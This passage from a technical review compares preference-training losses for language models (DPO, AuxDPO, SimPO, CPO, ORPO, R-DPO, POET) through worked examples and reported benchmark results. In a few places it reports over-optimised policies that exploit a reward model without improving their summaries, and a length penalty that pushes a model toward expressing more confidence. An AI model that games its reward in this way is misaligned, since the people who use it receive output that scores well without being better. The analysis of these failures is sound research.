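The Bradley-Terry model gives every response a single number, which limits the preferences it can represent. If judges prefer one summary to a second 73% of the time, and the second to a third 73% of the time, the model implies that they prefer the first to the third 88% of the time. It can't represent a case where most judges prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The model also hides disagreement between groups. If half of a chatbot's users want a technical explanation and half want a plain one, the two answers get equal rewards, although no user is indifferent between them. Zhou and Li (2026) object in *RMGAP* that most tests of reward models assume one universal preference. The prompts in their own benchmark make clear which style of answer the user wants.

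Doubts about this premise apply equally to implicit and explicit reward models, because RLHF normally trains the explicit model with the same Bradley-Terry loss.

Coverage matters more to DPO's particular problems. Comparisons fix only the differences in reward between the responses compared. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that for a match on pairs to imply a match between policies, the comparisons for each prompt must link the responses into one connected network. A dataset with a single pair per prompt links only two of the enormous number of possible responses.

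This is why the running example can't separate policy A from policy B. Suppose judges also compared the winning response with a third one, whose log-ratio is zero under both policies. Policy A would then predict that 55% of judges prefer the winning response, and policy B that only 38% do. If the winning response really was the better of the two, displacement would raise the loss given enough such judgements, which it doesn't do with only one pair per prompt.

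### The log-ratio of a single token

If the premises do hold, the log-ratio carries more information than a score for the whole response. In *From r to Q\**, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues treat writing as a series of decisions. The state $s$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action $a$ is the next token, and $s'$ is the state that follows. Each state has a value $V(s)$, the most that the policy can expect to earn from there on, after paying the KL penalty. For the optimal policy,

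$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s).$$

Reinforcement learning researchers call the right-hand side the *advantage* of the token, which is how much the policy gains by choosing it. When the advantages are added up along a response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the response's total reward minus the value of the prompt alone. The DPO loss compares two responses to the same prompt, so the prompt's value also cancels and the loss is unchanged.

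In a made-up example with $\beta = 1$, the reference model begins with token "a" or token "b" with equal probability. After "b", the response ends with reward 0. After "a", it continues with "c" for a reward of 2 or "d" for a reward of 0, again with equal probability. The value is 0.95 at the start and 1.43 after "a", so the advantage of "a" is 0.48 and the advantage of "c" is 0.57. Token "a" has a positive advantage despite having no reward of its own, because the response can only reach the reward of 2 through "a".

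On this reading, a running total of log-ratios estimates how well a partly written response is going, and searching for responses that are likely under the DPO policy is a form of planning. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues report that DPO assigns some credit to individual tokens, although judges compare only whole responses. They also report that a simple beam search, which extends several partial responses in parallel, improves on the plain DPO policy.

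The formula doesn't justify treating a token's log-ratio as that token's own reward. If "a" had earned 1 immediately, with a further 1 for "c" and −1 for "d", the totals, the optimal policy and every log-ratio would be the same as before. The formula also describes an optimal policy, and as an earlier section explained, any policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so a badly trained model's log-ratios are still valid advantages for a bad reward.

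### When the policy cannot express the true reward

Even a model with billions of parameters can't set the probability of every response independently, because there are far more possible responses than parameters. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, ask what DPO does when no setting of the parameters reproduces the true reward. Statisticians call an estimation problem of this kind *misspecified*. Let $n$ be the number of times that judges compare two responses, $p^*$ the true probability that they prefer the first, and $p_\theta$ the probability implied by the log-ratios. With unlimited data, DPO solves

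$$\min_\theta \sum_{x,\,y,\,y'} n(x,y,y')\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y \succ y' \mid x)\big).$$

DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards the policy can express. It finds the closest one, using a distance that gives more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. If the policy can express the true reward, the distance is zero and the frequencies don't matter. Otherwise, the reward DPO finds depends on which pairs the developers happened to collect.

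Their smallest example has one prompt and three responses, with true rewards of 2 (best), 1 (middle) and 0 (worst). The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the three responses probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1. At the start $\theta$ is zero and all three are equally likely. Raising $\theta$ makes the middle response more likely than the worst and the best response less likely than the worst, by the same factor. The true rewards rank both above the worst, but no value of $\theta$ makes both more likely than the worst.

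Now suppose almost all the comparisons are between the middle response and the worst. To match them, the implicit reward of the middle response must be 1 higher than that of the worst, and this forces the best response to be 1 lower. DPO has reversed the order of the two best responses. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives these probabilities:

| Training method and data | Best | Middle | Worst | Average true reward |
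|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs middle against worst | 9% | 67% | 24% | 0.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of all three pairs | 48% | 21% | 31% | 1.17 |
| AuxDPO, any mixture of all three pairs | 51% | 19% | 31% | 1.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 66% | 9% | 25% | 1.42 |

In the second row, training has made the model worse, which RLHF with an accurate reward would never do. Gopalan and colleagues prove the reversal for large $\beta$, where the changes are smaller but in the same direction. The outcome is also worse than displacement, because the best response loses probability while an inferior one gains it.

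DPO misses the optimal policy in this example even though the judges follow Bradley-Terry exactly, the supply of comparisons is unlimited and the optimisation is perfect. Coverage is also as good as it can be, because the reference model gives each response a probability of one third. Earlier theoretical work had argued that broad coverage of this kind is necessary for DPO to reach the optimal policy, and the example shows that it isn't sufficient.

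Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which is based on how RLHF behaves close to the reference model. There, the true reward affects the parameters only through the average, over the reference model's responses, of the reward times the gradient of the log-probability. Adding an amount $\delta$ to each response's reward therefore leaves RLHF's solution unchanged, as long as the average of $\delta$ times that gradient is zero. AuxDPO gives every response in the training data its own adjustable $\delta$, adds it to the implicit reward inside the DPO loss, and penalises any departure of that average from zero.

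In the example, the zero-average condition means that the best and middle responses must have the same $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 1.5 for them and 0 for the worst, the policy's implicit rewards need only be 0.5, −0.5 and 0 for the totals to equal the true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Every comparison then fits exactly, whatever the frequencies. The solution matches RLHF only when $\beta$ is large, which is why AuxDPO does not reach the RLHF solution in the table, where $\beta = 1$.

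Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects. It answered 25.4% of the questions correctly before preference training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. This doesn't establish that misspecification held DPO back, because an adjustable number for every response also lets training discount individual judgements that are wrong. The example with three responses and one parameter also doesn't show how far a large model is from expressing the true reward. The theorem does establish that the mixture of pairs can matter even when every label is correct.

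### Whether the reference model must already rank pairs well

Yang and colleagues propose a further condition for DPO to be equivalent to reinforcement learning. They argue that the two methods optimise the same objective only if RLHF's own optimal policy gives every winning response a higher probability than the losing one. This requires

$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x) > -\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

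The running example fails this condition if 70% of judges prefer the winning response, since a majority of that size can't overcome the reference model's 10-nat gap. According to Yang and colleagues, RLHF then yields a policy that still favours the losing response, while DPO optimises for a relative advantage over the reference model. DPO can stall among policies that, like A and B, narrow the reference model's gap but still rank the losing response higher.

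The condition identifies a real problem, but the equivalence doesn't depend on it. Yang and colleagues argue that the methods diverge because the DPO loss would fall if RLHF's optimal policy favoured the winning response slightly more. That is true of any pair whose labels all favour one response, including pairs that satisfy the condition. The running example fails the condition, but if its data record the judges' disagreement, with 70 choices one way and 30 the other, the average DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 0.85, which is exactly RLHF's solution. The projection result of Gopalan and colleagues also shows that DPO recovers the RLHF policy whenever the policy can express the true reward. Yang and colleagues accept in an appendix that the algebra of the derivation holds whether or not the condition is met.

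Without the condition, the ranking fails for both DPO and RLHF. Yang and colleagues found the condition violated in 45.5% of pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta = 0.1$. The reference model's gap between winning and losing responses had a standard deviation of 46.7 nats, while the average correction from the reward was 0.2 nats. That correction corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02, which would mean judges were split 50.5% to 49.5%. The reward scores were therefore probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale, and the 45.5% is best read as roughly the share of pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly.

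They also deliberately spoiled the reference model by fine-tuning it on the losing responses from 20% of the data, then ran DPO on the remainder. DPO achieved a length-controlled win rate of 17.2% on AlpacaEval 2, against 27.6% for their own method, which requires a larger margin for pairs that are improbable under the reference model. DPO evidently performs badly with a poor reference model. Since training also started from the spoiled model, the test can't show how much of DPO's poor result came from measuring reward against that model rather than from starting with it.

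### Implicit and explicit rewards on unseen responses

A reward should also be accurate on responses outside the training data. One can test this by comparing the implicit reward with an explicit reward model, as used in the older RLHF pipeline, trained from the same language model on the same pairs and with the same loss.

In an early comparison, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained implicit and explicit reward models from three open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They measured accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, and the explicit model was ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets of chat, question answering and summaries, the explicit model was ahead in over 90%. The implicit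 reward's accuracy was only modestly lower, by 3% on average and 7% at most.

The gap is puzzling because the two models are nearly identical. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces it to how each computes reward. An explicit model applies a linear function to the network's internal state at the end of the response. Raising the reward of one response therefore raises the reward of others with similar internal states, and these states tend to reflect meaning. An implicit reward depends on the probability of particular tokens, so making one phrase more likely makes other phrases less likely in the same place, even though they often mean the same thing.

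To isolate the effect, they trained both kinds of model on responses to a set of statements, with four agreeing responses as the winners and four disagreeing ones as the losers. Both models ranked these perfectly. On paraphrases that used different words, the explicit model still scored 100%, while the implicit one scored about 2%. Chance would give 50%, so training had taught the implicit reward to prefer disagreement when the wording was new. They also proved that in a simplified setting, where the internal states stay fixed and every response is one token long, the implicit reward's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at exactly 50% throughout training.

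Other researchers had instead attributed the gap to a DPO model having to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them, since writing is often harder. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is generally believed to be hard. A small DPO-trained model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, yet it never produced a valid route itself. Learning to recognise good answers evidently didn't require learning to write them. Razin and colleagues also trained explicit models on the internal states of every token, and implicit models with no reference term, but neither change accounted for the gap.

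In a more realistic test, they trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on chat or mathematics data. The table gives average accuracies. "New wording" means paraphrases and translations for the chat-trained models, and a different set of mathematics problems for the mathematics-trained models.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
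| Chat | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

In the third row, where the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, the implicit reward was about 10 points more accurate than the explicit model, contrary to the general verdict. Razin and colleagues do not establish why. The result doesn't directly contradict Lin and colleagues, who didn't test code or reasoning. But it means that "explicit models generalise better" is too simple a summary, because the size and even the direction of the gap depend on what changes between training and use.

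More recent results still favour explicit reward models where wording and style matter. For each instance in RMGAP, Zhou and Li generated four responses in different styles and wrote prompts that each suited only one. The DPO version of Tülu 3 8B picked the suitable response in 55.4% of pairwise comparisons, not far above chance. The explicit reward model from the same family scored 62.7%, and the best model in the benchmark scored 70.0%. The two Tülu models share a backbone, but Zhou and Li used them as released, so differences in training may contribute to the gap.

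### Whether a weak classifier can still be a good policy

A defender of the log-ratio can reply that low accuracy does little harm, because developers generally use DPO to train a model that writes good responses and may never use it to score responses from other sources. An accuracy test also counts every pair equally, including pairs of responses that the policy would almost never write. In RLHF, the reward model must score new text that the policy produces during training, so its errors feed back into the policy, whereas standard DPO computes rewards only for the responses in its dataset.

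The Hamiltonian cycle example shows that a model can be excellent at classification but useless at generation. Accuracy also does not detect displacement, since policies A and B would have the same accuracy.

Lin and colleagues provide some direct evidence for the reply. They started with an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, whose responses beat GPT-4's in 5.9% of AlpacaEval comparisons after correction for length. DPO raised this to 10.1%, although its implicit reward was a weaker classifier than an explicit reward model in their other tests. They then ran two more rounds of training, using a reward model to label winners and losers among the policy's new responses. The win rate rose to only 11.1% with the implicit reward, but to 13.9% with an explicit reward model. In this one small model, the implicit reward was good enough to train a better policy from existing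 labels, but its weakness as a classifier limited further gains when it was used to label new responses.

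## Rewards that use no reference model

DPO's reward depends on the reference model, but responses are generated without it, so DPO can leave a pair misranked. Three losses from the first half of 2024, SimPO, ORPO and CPO, compute the reward from the policy's probabilities alone.

Leaving out the reference model also saves time and memory. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports that its method took about 20% less running time and 10% less memory per GPU than DPO code that keeps the reference model in memory during training.

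### SimPO's reward and target margin

SimPO (simple preference optimisation) uses the length-normalised log-probability, which is the log-probability divided by the number of tokens $|y|$:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Under policy A, the winning response has an average log-probability of −98/50 = −1.96 nats per token, and the losing one has −95/40 = −2.375. The constant $\beta$ now only scales the reward and no longer penalises departure from a reference model. Per-token averages are small in magnitude, so Meng and colleagues set $\beta$ between 2 and 2.5, whereas DPO typically uses 0.1.

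Without the division by length, a 50-token response at 2 nats per token would have a log-probability 20 nats lower than a 40-token response with the same average. If the longer response is the preferred one, a loss on the undivided totals has to inflate its token probabilities to make up the difference, which risks degenerate text. DPO partly avoids this because subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes much of the effect of length.

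SimPO's loss on a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - \gamma\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive *target margin*. For Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on open data, Meng and colleagues chose $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$. With these values, the winning response must have 0.5 nats per token more than the losing one before the loss falls to $\log 2$, the level at which DPO starts. The target is not a hard requirement, since the loss keeps falling beyond it. A larger $\gamma$ simply keeps the pressure on a pair for longer.

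Meng and colleagues argue that the reward should match the quantity that guides generation, which they take to be approximately the average log-likelihood. They trained a model with DPO and found that, in almost half of the training pairs its implicit reward ranked correctly, the winning response had the lower average log-likelihood. With SimPO, the reward and the average log-likelihood rank responses the same way by definition.

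The argument is weak because ordinary decoding doesn't use a response's average log-probability. Beam search and multiple-choice tests often rank complete candidates by that average, but a chat model picks one token at a time, so a response's chance of appearing depends on its total log-probability. Policy A would therefore generate the losing response far more often than the winning one, even though SimPO gives the winning one the higher reward. SimPO's reward is still closer than DPO's to the quantity that determines generation.

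Length normalisation also changes the incentive weights. SimPO divides the winning response's weight by $|y_w|$ and the losing response's by $|y_l|$, so in the running example the winning response gets 0.8 times the weight of the losing one. This can make displacement worse. In the earlier example of overlapping gradients, the winning response's log-probability fell at a rate of 0.8 under equal weights. With the winning response's weight cut to 0.8 and the losing one's kept at 1, that log-probability would fall at a rate of 1.6. If the lengths were swapped, the winning response would get 1.25 times the weight of the losing one, just enough to stop the fall. Meng and colleagues defend the normalisation because, without it, longer sequences receive larger updates and can dominate training.

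### What each part of SimPO contributes

Meng and colleagues tested the two ingredients separately by removing each in turn. They started from two versions of Mistral 7B, one they fine-tuned on open data ("Base") and one released as a finished chat model ("Instruct"). The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The scores date from 2024, and a later section covers re-tests of SimPO and ORPO under equal tuning, but the differences between the variants are still informative.

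| Loss | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| SimPO with no target margin | 16.8% | 30.9% |

Length normalisation matters most. Without it, SimPO did worse than DPO and produced long, repetitive text. The average response to AlpacaEval prompts grew by a quarter on the Base model but became slightly shorter on the Instruct model. Meng and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between a model's per-token log-probability and the length of held-out responses. It was 0.82 without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO, so DPO's reference model also reduces the correlation, but by less than normalisation does.

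When Meng and colleagues raised SimPO's target margin $\gamma$, the reward ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but the average log-likelihood of the winning responses fell, so displacement worsened. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose at first and then declined. Meng and colleagues suggest a trade-off between fitting the reward and keeping the likelihoods well calibrated, and they tune $\gamma$ by hand.

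AlphaPO, covered in the next section, keeps the length-normalised probability but changes the function that converts it into a reward. CPO and ORPO instead add a loss term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response.

### CPO and the likelihood of the winning response

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues designed CPO for machine translation (*Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2024). Fine-tuning on human translations limited how good a model could become, because some of those translations were flawed. For translation into English, one automatic evaluator scored their 13-billion-parameter model above the human reference in 73% of cases. They therefore collected three translations of each sentence, from a human, GPT-4 and their model, and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring.

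CPO's preference term is the DPO loss with a uniform reference model, one that gives every response the same probability. The reference terms then cancel, and adding ordinary fine-tuning on the winning response gives

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

Xu and colleagues justify the first term with a theorem. If the reference model were an ideal policy that exactly matched the distribution of preferred responses, the DPO loss would be at most the loss with a uniform reference, up to a constant. Minimising the loss with a uniform reference would then lower an upper bound on the DPO loss. The assumption is unusual because it makes the reference model the target of training, whereas DPO normally uses it as the starting point. The theorem also doesn't show that the two losses have the same minimum.

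CPO doesn't divide its reward by the length of the response. This may matter little in translation, because two translations of the same sentence tend to be of similar length. Meng and colleagues found that CPO's responses in chat could be about 50% longer than SimPO's.

### ORPO's odds ratio

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) combines fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) motivated it in *ORPO* by fine-tuning OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the winning responses in HH-RLHF. The losing responses became more probable too. Fine-tuning teaches a model the general style of a dataset, which winning and losing responses share, and nothing in it makes the losing responses less probable. ORPO adds a mild penalty that does.

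Let $p_w$ and $p_l$ be the exponentials of the two length-normalised log-probabilities, which makes each the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. Under policy A, $p_w$ is 0.141 and $p_l$ is 0.093. The odds of a response are $p/(1-p)$, and the loss is

$$-\log p_w + \lambda \left[-\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p_w/(1-p_w)}{p_l/(1-p_l)}\right)\right].$$

The first term is the fine-tuning loss and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, is the alignment term. Hong and colleagues interpret odds of $k$ to mean that the model is $k$ times as likely to generate the response as not to. This holds for a response's actual probability, but not for $p$, which is a per-token average. The actual probability of policy A's winning response is $e^{-98}$, and its odds are practically the same.

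When token probabilities are low, $1-p$ is close to 1 and the log-odds margin is close to SimPO's margin with $\beta = 1$ and no target. The two differ when text is predictable. For average token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the log of the probability ratio is only 0.12, while the log of the odds ratio is 0.81. Hong and colleagues chose odds because a small difference in probability is then enough to give a low loss, so training need not suppress the losing response as heavily. When they fine-tuned with a probability ratio, the losing responses' log-probabilities quickly dropped below −4, whereas with odds this happened only after the model had begun to overfit.

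The gradient explains the difference. Differentiating the log-odds multiplies each response's gradient by $1/(1-p)$, a factor of 1.1 at $p = 0.1$ and 10 at $p = 0.9$. (The paper's prose says at one point that low likelihoods amplify the gradient, but its own formula implies the reverse.)

The alignment term also contains a second copy of the fine-tuning loss. Since $\sigma(\log(a/b)) = a/(a+b)$, substituting the two odds for $a$ and $b$ and clearing the fractions gives

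$$-\log p_w \;-\; \log(1-p_l) \;+\; \log\big[p_w(1-p_l) + p_l(1-p_w)\big].$$

The term $-\log p_w$ repeats the fine-tuning loss, and $-\log(1-p_l)$ penalises a high probability for the losing response. The remaining term falls when both responses become less probable, which can offset the benefit of a more probable winning response. The whole expression depends only on the ratio of the two odds, so ORPO's protection against displacement has to come mainly from the separate fine-tuning term.

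### Policies A and B without a reference model

The table shows the three losses applied to the running example. CPO's margin is the plain difference in log-probability, and none of the margins includes a scaling constant or target.

| | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning response, nats per token | −2.00 | −1.96 | −2.10 |
| Losing response, nats per token | −2.25 | −2.375 | −2.55 |
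| SimPO margin | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.450 |
| ORPO log-odds margin | 0.284 | 0.469 | 0.499 |
| CPO margin | −10 | −3 | −3 |
| ORPO's fine-tuning loss | 2.00 | 1.96 | 2.10 |

SimPO's loss is lower for policy B, which displaced the winning response, than for policy A. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the loss is 0.782 for A and 0.744 for B. The log-probability of each response is 7 nats lower under B than under A, a drop of 0.14 per token for the 50-token winner and 0.175 per token for the 40-token loser. The result depends on the lengths. If the winner had 40 tokens and the loser 50, policy A would have the lower loss. If they were equally long, SimPO, like DPO, would give both policies the same loss.

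ORPO's alignment term also slightly favours B, at 0.474 against 0.486 for A. The hidden copy of the fine-tuning loss favours A by 0.14, but the rest of the expression more than cancels it. The explicit fine-tuning term makes the total loss lower for A at $\lambda = 0.1$, at 2.01 against 2.15 for B, and $\lambda$ would have to exceed 12 for B to have the lower loss. CPO's preference term is equal for the two policies, so only its likelihood term separates them, by the full 7 nats.

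A reference-free reward addresses misranking but does not prevent displacement. SimPO addresses misranking only as measured by log-probability divided by length, and by that measure the reference model already ranked this pair correctly. CPO and ORPO resist displacement because they add a fine-tuning term.

That term doesn't always raise the probability of the winning response. Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with three values of $\lambda$. At 0.1, the winning responses became more probable and the losing ones did not become less so. At 0.5, the winning responses became more probable and the losing ones less probable. At 1.0, both became less probable as the gap between them widened. The fall in the winning responses is surprising because ORPO weights them heavily. At the reference model's probabilities in the running example, the winning response's incentive weight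 would be 2.5 times the losing response's at $\lambda = 1$, and 17 times at $\lambda = 0.1$. In the flow equations for a single pair, a ratio of 2.5 allows the winning response's probability to fall only if the losing response's gradient is more than 2.5 times as large as the winning response's. Interactions between pairs may explain the rest of the fall. In OPT-350M at $\lambda = 1$, the winning responses' probabilities rose about as much as under fine-tuning alone, so the outcome also depends on the model and the data.

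The Mistral model with $\lambda = 1$ scored worse than the one with $\lambda = 0.1$ on mathematics, reasoning and extracting information, but better on role play and the humanities. Meng and colleagues saw something similar on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on chat preferences.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | SimPO | CPO | ORPO |
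|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 28 | 22 | 22 | 33 | 42 |
| Mistral Instruct | 40 | 40 | 35 | 39 | 37 |
| Llama 3 Base | 46 | 39 | 32 | 47 | 50 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 69 | 50 | 51 | 67 | 65 |

Three of the four starting models kept more of their mathematical ability under CPO and ORPO than under DPO and SimPO. Meng and colleagues suggest that ORPO's fine-tuning term is responsible, and that losses without one may fail to raise the probability of preferred answers. That could be especially harmful in mathematics, where a single wrong token can make an answer wrong. The evidence is only suggestive, because RRHF, an earlier ranking loss with the same kind of fine-tuning term, cut the first model's score from 28% to 5%. SLIME, another reference-free loss, protects winning and losing responses separately, and a later section covers it with other ways of weighting the two.

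### What the reference model contributed

The penalised objective behind DPO has a counterpart with no reference model. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025), the KL penalty gives way to a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

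The policy that maximises expected reward plus $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy is proportional to $e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$. Solving for the reward gives $\alpha \log \pi^*(y \mid x)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. As in DPO, this term cancels when the rewards of two responses to the same prompt are subtracted. The resulting loss depends on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, without a reference model, and is the same as CPO's preference term.

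SimPO adds length normalisation and a target margin. Çağatan and Akgün describe both as practical additions that the derivation doesn't supply. Length normalisation nearly follows, however, if the entropy bonus is itself divided by length, so that the objective is the average of $r(x,y) - \frac{\alpha}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\alpha}{|y|} \log \pi^*(y \mid x) + \frac{\alpha}{|y|} + c(x).$$

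The constant $c(x)$ cancels, leaving SimPO's reward plus $\alpha/|y|$. With $\alpha = 2$ and responses of 50 and 40 tokens, the extra term changes the margin by only 0.01.

The derivation also shows that an entropy bonus can't replace the information the reference model provides about which text is plausible. If a prompt has two possible responses with equal rewards, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, the KL-penalised optimum keeps those probabilities, while the maximum-entropy optimum makes them 50% each. For a real language model with an uninformative reward, the KL penalty would leave the fluent reference model unchanged, while the entropy bonus would spread probability evenly over every possible string of tokens, nearly all of them gibberish.

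Çağatan and Akgün tested the consequences in online reinforcement learning, where an explicit reward model scores the policy's new responses. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using the length-normalised entropy bonus. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which works well with a KL penalty, all three models quickly over-optimised, meaning that they exploited the reward model without writing better summaries. Lowering the learning rate to $10^{-7}$ stabilised the smallest and largest models. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised even at half that rate and never improved on its fine-tuned starting point.

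The entropy bonus does not explain why some runs stayed stable. The smallest model did about as well with the bonus set to zero, and in runs that went wrong, entropy tended to rise as over-optimisation set in. The results cover only one task, because Çağatan and Akgün could not reproduce the DPO baselines they needed on a second dataset. They also come from single runs, so the odd behaviour of the middle-sized model may be chance.

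These failures don't show that SimPO is unstable, because SimPO trains on a fixed set of responses, so the policy can't search for text that a reward model would overrate. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed data and the target margin compensate for the lack of a reference model. Meng and colleagues attribute the stability to small learning rates, varied preference data and the robustness of pretrained models. They found that SimPO's KL divergence from the starting model, measured on held-out winning responses, stayed reasonably small. They saw no collapse with proper tuning, but they acknowledge that a model could reach a low loss while its writing degenerates. SimPO's stability therefore comes from how developers run it, since no term in the loss keeps the policy close to the starting model.

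### Bringing the reference model back

The reference model has another function in DPO, which becomes visible if its terms are grouped together. The reward margin is

$$\beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big] - \beta\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The second bracket acts as a target that differs from pair to pair. In the running example it is $0.1 \times (-10) = -1$, so DPO starts from a very lenient target that leaves the winning response 10 nats behind. SimPO's fixed $\gamma$ sets the same target lead for every pair. This helps correct misranking, but it also pushes hard on pairs where the reference model rightly gave the winning response a low probability, including mislabelled pairs.

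The α-DPO loss keeps SimPO's length-normalised reward but restores a target that varies between pairs. The target is higher when the policy already favours the winning response more strongly than the reference model does. This adjustment depends on the difference between the two log-ratios, so, like DPO, it does not detect displacement.

Developers can also correct length bias by keeping DPO's reward and adjusting only for length. R-DPO adds $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ to DPO's reward margin. When the winning response is longer, this term increases the margin, so training puts less weight on a preference that length might explain. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the 10 extra tokens in the running example add 0.5 to the margin, which raises it from 0.7 to 1.2 for both policies and lowers the gradient factor from 0.033 to 0.023. The correction depends only on the lengths, so it does not address displacement.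 In tests by Meng and colleagues, R-DPO's AlpacaEval responses were shorter than DPO's for all four starting models, and its length-controlled win rate was higher for three of them.

The more recent *Reward Bias Substitution* questions whether removing one bias in this way improves a model overall. In its experiments, a length penalty shortened the responses of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty caused both changes. The paper's explanation is that length, confidence and similar features are correlated with one another and with high scores, so a policy that can no longer raise its score through length will raise it in another way.

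That experiment used reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model and did not test R-DPO or SimPO, but it shows that shorter responses are not enough evidence that a correction has worked. The paper also surveyed 30 published bias corrections and found that none reported enough to distinguish removing a bias from moving it elsewhere. It recommends measuring several features at once, such as length, confidence and flattery, in the trained policy's responses.

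### Whether averages undervalue early tokens

SimPO's reward is an average over the tokens in a response, so every token has the same weight. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, argue that this undervalues the opening tokens. A model is least certain at the start of a response, and an early mistake affects everything after it. But in a 50-token response, the first five tokens get only a tenth of the total weight. They make the same objection to DPO, whose log-ratio is an unweighted sum over tokens.

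To see how much depends on a response's opening, researchers cut off the responses in 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs at different points, had two models complete them, and scored the completions with a reward model. Even when the openings were short, those from winning responses led to higher-scoring completions than those from losing responses. The gap widened as the openings grew longer, but by less and less.

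The proposed remedy, POET, cuts both responses to the length of the shorter one before training and leaves the loss unchanged. In the running example, the winning response would lose its last 10 tokens. POET relies on the preference still holding after the cut, and in the paper's checks the ranking stayed the same in 91% to 99% of cases. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

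| Starting model | DPO | DPO with POET | SimPO | SimPO with POET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 12.9% | 24.7% | 20.0% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3 Base | 16.9% | 28.4% | 28.0% | 33.8% |

The gains are large, but they don't isolate the effect of early tokens, because cutting the responses to equal length also removes a known source of bias, the difference in their lengths. DPO's responses became shorter with POET, as one would expect if length bias had been part of the problem. On a stronger starting model, Llama 3 Instruct, POET raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 65.9% to 70.4%, but lowered its uncorrected win rate from 63.3% to 58.2% and its score on the harder Arena-Hard benchmark from 36.3% to 29.1%.

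Xiao and colleagues also prove that comparing openings of equal length leads to the same optimal policy as comparing whole responses, if the comparison includes the value of the best continuation from each opening. POET leaves those values out, on the grounds that they differ little once the openings are long enough. By this theorem, computing the reward over the whole response does not change the optimal policy. The gap they describe concerns how well training with a limited number of whole-response labels teaches a model to begin its answers.

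## Changing the shape of the reward function

SimPO and CPO drop the reference model but still compute the reward from the logarithm of a probability. In DPO, the logarithm comes from the KL penalty, and a different penalty gives a different function of the same probabilities. Policies A and B have equal reward margins under DPO only because the logarithm makes the margin a difference between log-ratios. Most other functions would give them different margins.

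### From a penalty to a reward

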